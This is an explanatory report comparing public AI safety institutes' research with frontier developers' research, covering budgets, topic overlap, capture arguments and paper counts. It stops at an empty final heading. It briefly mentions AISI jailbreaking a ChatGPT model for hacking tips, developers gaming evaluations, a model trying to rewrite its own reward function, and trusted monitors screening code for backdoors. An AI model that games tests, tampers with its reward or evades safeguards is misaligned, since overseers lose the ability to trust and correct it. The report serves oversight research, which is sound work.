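# Do public AI safety institutes duplicate or complement frontier developers' safety research?

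## Who does public and company safety research, and what counts as duplication

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Other governments have since set up their own, some with "security" or "standards" in the name instead of "safety". The institutes study many of the same dangers as the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies are far richer than the institutes and already employ their own researchers. An institute might repeat the developers' work, study what they leave out, or check their results from outside. Most likely it does some of each.

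### The public institutes

Until late 2023, companies normally just briefed officials about the risks of their models, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). At the British government's Bletchley Park summit that November, the participating companies agreed to independent testing of their latest models, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to build capacity for such tests and coordinate research.

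The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak has since defended the institute on grounds of independence, without pointing to any subject that the companies were neglecting: "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI Safety Institutes*, gives two further reasons for having public institutes. Developers evaluate their models without a common standard of quality, and some tests that touch on national security require people with clearance to handle sensitive information.

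*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups the British, American and Japanese bodies as a "first wave". All three are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Testing models is central to their work, which includes doing research, helping to write standards and connecting governments with industry. Because they cannot regulate, they depend on developers' cooperation for early access to models. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it has legal powers under the AI Act.

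Both of the original institutes have changed their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the British body would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported that the name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. AISI still lists broader research subjects, including alignment (how reliably AI systems behave as intended) and the resilience of society.

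The American institute has had three names. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. In autumn 2026 President Trump began a drive to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. By 12 October Reuters was using the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards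 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also uses the new name, but still lists a summer 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 under the name CAISI.

The two bodies differ greatly in size. AISI says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, with separate teams for policy and operations. In October 2026, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, announced another £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would nearly double AISI's annual funding if spread over two years, or raise it by a little more than a third if spread over five.

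CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, or roughly six to nine times as much. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. In November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Any judgement about what public institutes contribute therefore rests mainly on AISI.

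### The developers' research

Developers do some safety research for commercial reasons, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. Much of the work concerns alignment. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers and look for methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In one such method, a second model criticises a long computer program before a human decides whether to accept it. Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the computations that produce its answers. Others build model organisms of misalignment, which are models they deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness or a tendency to flatter, so that they can study it and test remedies.

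Developers also build safeguards, which are technical measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. In pre-deployment testing, staff check before release whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and whether its protections are weak. Post-deployment research is the study of how AI systems behave and affect people once they are in use. Multi-agent safety covers risks that arise when several AI systems interact. For example, rival firms' AI purchasing agents might start fixing prices without being told to.

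Developers are better placed than any institute to do most of this research. They have the model's internals, the training data and the usage records, and they can change the product when they find a fault. AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Both statements can be true if the access excludes the details of training. But developers have a financial stake in their results and choose which of them to publish, and published counts of company papers show that they cover some subjects more than others.

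### Duplication and its neighbours

Research duplicates earlier work when it uses the same method to answer the same question and adds no information. Suppose a developer and two universities have each run the same public chemistry quiz on the same freely downloadable model and obtained the same score. An institute that ran the quiz again would spend money and learn almost nothing.

Independent replication can superficially resemble duplication, but it is informative because the party repeating the test or study has different incentives. For instance, a developer might run a trial and report that its new model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, and an institute with nothing to sell might then repeat the trial.

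This example uses invented numbers to show how much the second trial adds. Suppose an outsider thinks, before any test, that the model is 80% likely to be safe. The developer's staff would pass a safe model 95% of the time, but they would also pass an unsafe one half the time, because the launch is close and they read borderline results generously. The probability that the model is safe and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A pass therefore raises the outsider's confidence that the model is safe to 0.76/0.86, or about 88%. The institute then runs the trial. It also passes safe models 95% of the time, but it passes unsafe ones only 10% of the time. If the model passes again, the two probabilities become 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.722 and 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010, and confidence rises to almost 99%. If the developer's staff had instead repeated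 their own trial and read the results just as generously, confidence would have stayed at 88%.

The gain depends on the two parties making separate mistakes. If the trial is badly designed, an institute that copies it also copies the flaw. Closeness to the companies also reduces the gain, and according to IAPS, some analysts worried about this with the first institutes. Political pressure could do the same. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear that the centre will now tone down its findings in deference to the industry.

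Complementary research covers what the other side leaves out or makes the other side's work more useful. Testing whether a model reveals classified weapons information is one example, because most company staff could not lawfully see the correct answers. AISI's Inspect, free software for evaluating models, is also complementary because other researchers can build their own tests on it.

Crowding out happens when public spending displaces research that others would have done anyway. If an institute hires five interpretability researchers from a developer, and the developer does not replace them, the public programme grows by five people but the total number of researchers stays the same. Institutes and developers recruit from the same small pool of people. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that the institutes must compete with well-funded companies for engineers, and that AISI opened an office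 in San Francisco after hiring top researchers from large AI companies. AISI can hardly compete on pay, since its salaries below senior leadership stop at £145,000, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

To tell whether an institute has crowded out other research, one needs to know what research people would have done without the institute's work and funding. This is hard to observe, even when public money appears to have done the opposite and drawn in private money. For example, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the two companies have backed the Alignment Project, AISI's programme of support for alignment research. But they might otherwise have spent the same sum on similar work of their own.

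A funder with a fixed budget should respond differently to duplication, independent replication, complementary work and crowding out. It should move money from duplicative research to another question. It should keep funding independent replication, which provides a check on the companies' findings, and protect the institute's independence from them. If the work is complementary, the funder should ask whether the gap was worth filling, because developers sometimes ignore a subject for the good reason that it leads nowhere. Crowding out reduces the return even on excellent research. If every public pound leads developers to cut 40p from the same line of work, £10 million of public money adds only £6 million of research.

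### Measuring topic overlap

Nobody seems to have published a study that sorts institute and company research under one scheme, so there is no ready figure for how much the two have in common. A simple measure of topic overlap, the degree to which two bodies spread their research over the same subjects, is easy to construct. Sort each body's output into topics and work out what share of its total falls in each. Then take the smaller of the two shares for every topic and add these up:

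overlap = Σ min(cᵢ, pᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the companies' share for topic i and pᵢ is the public institute's. The result runs from 0, when the two have no topic in common, to 1, when they divide their effort identically. Ecologists use the same sum to compare the diets of two species.

With three topics and invented shares, it works like this:

| Topic | Companies | Institute | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
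| Training methods for alignment | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model testing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Alignment theory | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An overlap of 0.6 suggests that the companies and the institute have a fair amount in common and also clear specialities. But someone else might reasonably group training methods and theory as "alignment". That merged topic would make up 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the companies' research and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 of the institute's, while model testing would stay at 0.3 for both. The overlap would then rise to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, a perfect match, although neither side's research has changed.

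A finer scheme can lower the overlap. Suppose that all the companies' testing concerns cyberattacks and all the institute's concerns political persuasion. If model testing is split into these two topics, its contribution drops from 0.3 to zero, and the overlap for the original table falls from 0.6 to 0.3. So the same two bodies of research can score 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0.

Merging topics can raise the measured overlap or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because the smaller of two bodies' combined shares is always at least as large as the sum of the smaller shares in each topic. A single category called "AI safety" gives an overlap of 1.0 for any two bodies that work in the field, while a separate category for every paper gives 0 unless they wrote papers together. The breadth of the categories can therefore determine the result, so an overlap figure means little without the list of topics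 used to calculate it.

The measure has other limitations. It compares shares rather than totals, so an institute with 20 papers can match a company with 500. It also misses research that stays private, and The New York Times reported that AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

Even sensible categories cannot show whether work on a shared topic is duplicated. OpenAI builds and tests safeguards for its chatbots, and AISI attacks them, so any scheme would put much of their work under the same heading. Yet in spring 2026 an AISI team needed only about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips from it. The institute passes such findings to the companies so that they can try to fix the fault, but a count of topics would not distinguish this work from a fourth run of the chemistry quiz.

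## Three views of what public institutes add

Whether overlap between institutes' and developers' research matters depends on what one thinks an institute is for. Some researchers want institutes to study what developers neglect. Critics suspect that institutes will instead follow the developers' lead, because institutes depend on developers for staff and access to models. Others welcome some overlap, because developers have reasons to test their own products leniently. Some think-tank researchers hold more than one of these views, arguing both for filling gaps and for paying for a second tester.

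### Filling the gaps

The economic case for filling gaps is that markets may provide too little safety, because a company bears the costs of its safety work but cannot capture all the benefits, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Suppose a method for stopping AI agents from colluding would cost £5 million to develop and be worth £50 million to the world, including £2 million to the company that developed it. No company would pay for the work, because it would lose £3 million. Companies might also hold back in the hope that a competitor will develop the method. But if the method were worth £6 million to the British public, the British government would gain by paying for it alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may be in this position.

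Some safety research pays for itself, so this argument is stronger for some topics than for others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to identify topics that companies would leave alone. They sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. But companies do not publish everything, and a company that has found a way to resist attacks has good reason to hide it from attackers, so the researchers also asked what a company would gain from working on each topic.

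They considered three motives companies might have for doing safety research. The first is reputation, because a company known for safety can attract customers and skilled staff more easily and avoids the embarrassment of a serious accident. The second is regulation, because a company may need a technique to comply with present or future rules. The third is that the research also improves the company's products.

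Companies already have three reasons to improve ordinary training on people's ratings of a model's answers. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users, which protects the company's reputation. It also makes the chatbot less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may forbid. The largest benefit is that the chatbot becomes much more helpful, because it responds to what the user wants instead of just continuing the text. An institute that tried to improve this kind of training would be competing with those companies.

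Delaney and colleagues put some much more speculative methods under the same heading and expected companies to be less interested in them. One example is debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate may one day help with scalable oversight, but it does little for today's products. A topic that companies research heavily can therefore still include methods they neglect.

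Companies have mixed commercial incentives to research multi-agent safety. A company is clearly to blame if its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but if purchasing agents from three companies together push up a price, it may be unclear who is at fault, so each company's reputation is less at risk. The same uncertainty makes it hard to write effective rules, which weakens the regulatory motive. Companies that wanted to test their agents together might also worry about competition law. But the research could be useful to them, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. None of the 80 papers was mainly about multi-agent safety, although the search missed some relevant work by DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to become more relevant to companies, but thought the problem of blame might remain.

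Companies have little incentive to pursue safety by design, which means finding a new way to build AI that is safer from the start, instead of training today's kind of model and then searching it for dangerous behaviour. One proposal is to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a chosen threshold. Such long-term, uncertain work attracts little public attention, so it does little for a company's reputation. Regulators cannot sensibly require a company to make a scientific breakthrough. The resulting systems might also be simpler and less capable at first than those the companies already sell.

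A company can have a motive to avoid a topic. Research on model organisms of misalignment might alarm the public and give governments evidence for new regulation. If an accident followed, the research might also help show that the company had known about the danger and been negligent. Yet Anthropic researchers pioneered this work. Delaney and colleagues also suspected that Anthropic's values and history might explain the attention to interpretability better than commercial motives do. They left companies' values out of their analysis, partly because they thought companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grew. Their three tests are therefore a guide to commercial pressure, which a determined company can resist.

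They concluded that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might all progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society. Delaney and Guest state the policy conclusion in the title of *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps. Governments and Philanthropists Should Fill Them*. The think tank Centre for Future Generations goes further in *We have no science of safe AI*, arguing that policymakers should establish a whole science of safe AI because industry "is unlikely to prioritise it on its own".

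Delaney and colleagues left open how promising each neglected approach was, whether it might do harm, and which institutions were well placed to pursue it. As *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out, their study also covers only technical research on safety before release, so it cannot reveal gaps in research on AI that people already use.

The AI Security Institute's criteria for choosing research only partly fit the gap-filling view. According to *Our Research Agenda*, the institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse. It also looks for solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". This last criterion concerns what a government body does well rather than what companies neglect, so a government might be the best body to study attacks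 on power stations even if every developer were studying them too.

AISI's research on crime shows what a government can contribute. AISI worked with other parts of government to write a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and tested various models on them. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. AISI tells developers where their models fail to refuse. The developers can retrain the models, but they lack the Home Office's knowledge of how criminals operate.

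### Following the developers

According to the mirroring argument, an institute comes to see the risks as developers do, and so chooses similar topics, because it hires from their laboratories and needs their permission to examine unreleased models. This would be a mild form of capture, in which an industry gains influence over the public body that is supposed to watch it. Critics have published parts of this argument, but the conclusion about topics is an inference from those parts.

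Nobody disputes that AISI has recruited from DeepMind and other leading laboratories. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a think-tank commentary by a Google public policy fellow, says that this hiring helped to build trust with companies. It presents that trust as a strength, but a critic could cite it as a sign that the two sides are too close.

People also move in the other direction. Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as prime minister, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he made any decision in office in expectation of the role. Such moves are good evidence of contact between government and the companies, but weak evidence that companies influence what AISI studies. AISI also recruits from well outside the industry. The New York Times described it as a mix of weapons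 inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, and reported that some staff came from British intelligence agencies.

Critics have a stronger case when they point to AISI's dependence on developers for access to their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. Its *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had requested. Even when testers had access, they could usually only prompt a model and read its answers, without seeing the training data.

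CEPA reports that AISI has since reached access agreements with several large developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI "highly effective" in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but write that its operating model, based on early access to models, has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten critical gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements.

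This dependence might affect which topics AISI studies. For example, AISI might have a year to spend either attacking a chatbot's safeguards or studying whether the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. The developer would probably welcome the attacks, because it would get a free list of faults to fix, but it might be slower to hand over the usage records that the loneliness study would require. AISI could then choose the attacks because they were easier to arrange, even if nobody had forbidden the loneliness study.

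The Ada Lovelace Institute also objects to the view of risk that institutes and developers share. It argues that current evaluation methods suit companies better than the public, and it wants public-interest research as "a counterweight to research designed by and for industry". In 2025 it asked who should decide what "safe AI" means, as MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) reported. In July 2026 it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but complained that AISI's work was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

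Institutes and developers might share a view of risk simply because their researchers have similar training. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics on how they would investigate four risks, including human extinction and the erosion of people's skills. For serious risks that are already present, researchers who study AI's effects on people and society rated methods with human participants 0.74 points more useful than methods without them. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, who also collaborated least with other disciplines. An institute that hired mainly technical researchers might therefore choose the same kinds of test as developers, even without pressure from developers. But about 70% of the respondents worked in academia, so the survey is only indirect evidence about institutes.

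AISI has replied to some of these concerns. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it called itself "an independent evaluator" and said that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* justifies working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the grounds that governments learn more about the risks and developers make their systems more secure. AISI has also described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight", as techUK (2024) noted, and it leaves release decisions to the developers. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

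These replies explain why AISI works with developers, but not how it avoids thinking like them. Its sources of information provide a better answer. AISI develops scenarios for cyberattacks with the National Cyber Security Centre, and scenarios for crime with the Home Office and law enforcement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has separately described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. If the security services and the developers worry about the same dangers, AISI and the developers will study many of the same subjects even without copying each other.

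So similar topics alone do not establish capture. A critic would have a much stronger case with an example of AISI dropping an important subject because a developer disliked it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 critique gives no such example, but AISI does not publish the full scope of its research, so outsiders might never hear of one.

### Paying for a second tester

Delaney and colleagues warned funders that they might waste money by duplicating companies' research, but made an exception for safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous. Companies have good reasons to run these tests, since passing helps their reputation and may satisfy regulators. But failing would hurt them, so they also have a reason to make the tests easy. Even a company acting in good faith may prefer to design its own tests, because they fit its way of working or because outsiders do not know all the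 technical details. The resulting tests could look rigorous but be hard to fail.

A company could pay an outside firm to test its model, but a firm that relies on developers for its income may find that easy tests win more business. Some financial auditors, who are also paid by the companies they audit, seem to have become lax for this reason. Delaney and colleagues therefore saw value in public and philanthropic support for evaluations "regardless of how much AI companies are doing".

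The Ada Lovelace Institute describes two ways to game an evaluation: training the model on the test questions, and choosing the tests strategically. To illustrate the second with invented numbers, suppose that four tests each have an independent 60% chance of detecting that a model is dangerous. A developer that runs all four and publishes only the most favourable result can report a pass unless every test detects the danger, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The dangerous model therefore appears to pass about 87% of the time. An institute that commits in advance to one of these tests will pass the model only 40% of the time, so its result is more trustworthy even though its test is no better than the developer's. Confidential methods help prevent the first kind of gaming, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has not seen.

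Both evaluators and developers of AI models have voiced support for outside testing. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of AISI, an evaluator, has stressed "the importance of independent evaluation", according to Computer Weekly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", as CEPA reports. A non-profit manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business incentive to make their models seem "extremely robust", and that people trust it because they think the companies have the best scientists.

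CEPA also counts access to classified information in the institutes' favour, and this access can change what a tester looks for. Suppose intelligence officers know which step in making a certain weapon has defeated terrorists in the past. A team with security clearance can test whether a model helps with that step. A developer without this information might spend its time on a step that terrorists can already manage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, explains that the US government also uses a classified threshold to determine which models are covered by a voluntary government preview before release, under a 2026 executive order.

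This secrecy makes the argument hard to check, because outsiders cannot tell whether a classified test is any good or whether it repeats a developer's earlier work. AISI lists dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that people could use for good or harm, as one of its six risk areas, but leaves the details out of its published agenda.

A second test is also less useful if it has no consequences. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version of a model but the public uses another that behaves differently. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when an institute and a company disagree about safety. Three years after AISI began work, the committee still lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among Britain's gaps.

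The case for a second tester does not justify an unlimited number of them, because each additional tester reduces the risk by less than the one before. If each independent tester has a 60% chance of detecting a danger, a dangerous model gets past one tester 40% of the time, past two 16% of the time and past three about 6% of the time. A sixth tester would lower the chance of a miss by less than one percentage point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, and CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping and confusing standards.

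### Four questions that divide the views

Institutes can fill gaps only if developers leave important subjects uncovered. Published papers are the obvious evidence of what developers cover, and commercial motives provide a rough check on that evidence. Among topics with few papers, one with little commercial value, such as safety by design, is more likely to be a real gap than one with obvious commercial value, such as making chatbots more honest, because developers may be studying the latter without publishing.

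Even if the gaps are real, institutes may not work on them. An institute that mirrored the developers would concentrate on the subjects they favour and neglect the rest, so substantial public research on a subject that developers have little reason to study would count against the mirroring argument. The gap-filling argument would be much weaker if an institute did nearly all its work on subjects that developers also favour, whatever its reasons.

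When institutes and developers study the same thing, the institute may find a serious fault that the developer missed, which is strong evidence for paying a second tester. Agreement between them is harder to interpret, since both may have made the same mistake.

Finally, some of the research that public institutes fund might have happened without them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more research on several topics with few papers, including honesty and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Public money for these topics might only have brought the research forward by a year or two. Other public bodies may also fund topics that companies neglect. By 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was backing research on mathematically guaranteed safety with £59 million, so Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to receive a lot of attention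 even if companies ignored it. If AISI had then put £5 million into the same research, it would have been adding to work that another part of the British government was already funding.

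## What developers publish and what they leave out

Two studies have counted frontier developers' safety publications, and each found subjects that companies publish little about. Delaney and colleagues covered three companies from January 2022 to July 2024. Strauss and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, covered five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The gaps they found overlap little, mainly because the two teams defined safety differently.

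Both counts cover only their own periods, and the field changes quickly. Across safety research as a whole, the share of papers on interpretability fell from 56% in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). The shift is large, although the shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers.

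### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues drew up eleven categories of research after consulting experts and reading research agendas and surveys of the field. They included only technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They excluded research on systems already in use, technical tools for governing AI (such as ways to make models harder to steal), and work on making society more resilient (such as using AI to defend against cyberattacks).

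The researchers searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and used a program to collect papers from arXiv, an online archive where AI researchers post their work. The program kept a paper if its title contained a term related to safe AI development and its first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. Papers on the companies' websites qualified regardless of who the first author was. The researchers then judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

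The researchers assigned each of the 80 remaining papers to one category. When a paper fit several, they chose the best match. They used a language model to check their choices.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to assess the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand | 19 |
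| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce any tendency to acquire power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match the information it holds | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find new ways to build AI that is safe from the start | 2 |
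| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with a deliberate fault and study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model could do even if it worked against its developer | 0 |
| Total | | 80 |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. Human feedback alone has more papers than the nine smallest categories combined, but it is a broad category that includes ordinary chatbot training, debate, and methods in which one model grades another against written principles.

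### Errors and omissions in the first count

Delaney and colleagues counted 61 papers in the first version of the study, then raised the total to 80 after correcting a coding error, but the old figure still circulates. The correction added ten papers on human feedback, two each on interpretability, robustness, safety evaluations and unlearning, and one on honest AI.

The correction unintentionally tested how stable the results are. It added almost a third more papers, but the four largest categories stayed in the same order. None of the added papers were on multi-agent safety, model organisms or safety by design, the three subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting. But the first version had counted no papers on unlearning, and readers could easily have concluded that these companies had published nothing on it. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable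 than the difference between zero papers and two.

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote that the corrected data still missed about half of the company's interpretability output from the period. Conmy was commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong about the study. The comment listed three missing papers, along with two missing blog posts that Conmy considered as good as an Anthropic update included in the data. Conmy also listed two papers that would count under a broad definition of interpretability, arguing that the study had defined human feedback just as broadly.

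Oscar Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of the papers because their titles lacked the right keywords and DeepMind's website did not link to them. The team declined to add them because correcting the record for one company and one subject would have made the comparison between companies less consistent. As for the Anthropic update, Anthropic called it a paper on its website, and the team had deferred to each company on what a paper was.

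If the count had included all seven of Conmy's items, interpretability would have had 26 of 87 papers, or 30% instead of 24%, and would still have come second. The comparison between companies would have changed more. Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the uncorrected count. With Conmy's additions, DeepMind and OpenAI together would have been roughly level with Anthropic. Nobody seems to have checked the other categories in the same way, so they may have similar omissions.

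Companies also differ greatly in what they post on their websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, collected 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023, but found only 86 posts on Anthropic's blog since 2021 and 59 on OpenAI's since 2016. DeepMind's index lists academic papers of every kind, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose what to feature on their blogs. A method that relies partly on websites will reflect some of these differences in publishing practice as well as the research itself.

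Because each paper gets only one label, a single labeling decision can also change the count for a small category a lot. One OpenAI paper was about prover-verifier games, in which a model learns to write answers that a weaker model can check. The language model put it under interpretability, and the researchers moved it to human feedback. They also moved a DeepMind paper on how to define an agent from interpretability to safety by design, where it made up half of the category. Other papers could reasonably have gone either way. For example, in one Anthropic experiment, a model tried to rewrite its own reward function. Delaney and colleagues discuss the experiment as work on power-seeking but note that it overlaps with model organisms, and moving it there would double the count for that category.

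The zero for multi-agent safety is partly an artefact of the search, because at least one developer, DeepMind, was clearly studying the subject. DeepMind researchers had developed Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate, and released a second version during the period. The search missed it because its title, "Melting Pot 2.0", contains none of the search terms. Other relevant work was missed because the first author was not at DeepMind or DeepMind's website did not link to the paper. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, although the team did not describe its work as safety research.

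The zero for research on controlling untrusted AIs has a different explanation. In one form of control, a weaker, trusted model screens code written by a stronger one and flags anything that looks like a hidden way in for attackers. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper, from any source, that was explicitly presented as control research. It appeared in December 2023, less than eight months before the count ended, so companies had little time to respond. Companies had earlier done some technically similar work, using one model to help people check another, but under other names.

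The table leaves out unpublished work, which may distort it more than any of these errors. Companies may hold back research that would help competitors build better models or interest foreign governments, or they may not bother to write it up. *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, Stein-Perlman's later collection based partly on the same data, says that companies make their safety researchers publish less. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports similar complaints from DeepMind researchers, but only second-hand.

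The ranking could be wrong if companies withhold more research on some subjects than on others. Suppose companies published nine in ten of their interpretability papers but only three in ten of their robustness papers, because those would help attackers. The 19 published papers on interpretability would then represent about 21 pieces of research, while the 10 on robustness would represent about 33. Robustness would move from a distant third to well ahead of interpretability. These publication rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

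Counting papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, even if the list is complete. Stein-Perlman called the method "crude" for this reason and hoped to have safety researchers score each paper on the later list, but gave up on the plan, expecting trouble finding people willing to do it. Stein-Perlman also describes the list itself as unreliable. The number of papers in a category therefore roughly shows how much attention companies gave it, but is a poor measure of their progress.

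### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues studied a much larger body of work. They covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Their main source was OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, which they searched for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers by Anthropic, so they added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. Some of this material came from Delaney and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence about those companies.

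The initial set contained 9,439 papers on generative AI. To find the ones about safety and reliability, the researchers first kept papers that contained words such as "alignment", "privacy", "bias" or "testing". A language model then checked whether each remaining paper was on topic. It accepted 1,178 papers, 795 academic and 383 corporate, and sorted them into eight categories using their titles and abstracts.

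Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The method gives every author equal weight and counts an author with several affiliations towards only one of them.

The counting method can greatly change how much credit a developer gets for joint work. Suppose a paper has four Stanford authors, including the first author, and one DeepMind author. DeepMind gets a fifth of a paper under fractional authorship, but nothing under the rules that Delaney and colleagues used, unless its website links to the paper. If the DeepMind researcher were the first author, the company would get a fifth of a paper under fractional authorship and a whole paper under Delaney and colleagues' rules.

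After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI, of which 255, or about one in six, concerned safety and reliability. The universities had 3,578, of which 438, or about one in eight, concerned those topics.

Corporate safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities, and there was very little on the safety of AI agents. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which tracked keywords in OpenAI's papers and web articles from 2015 to 2025, similarly found that safety and risk dominated both and that ethics was marginal throughout.

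### The search for high-risk uses

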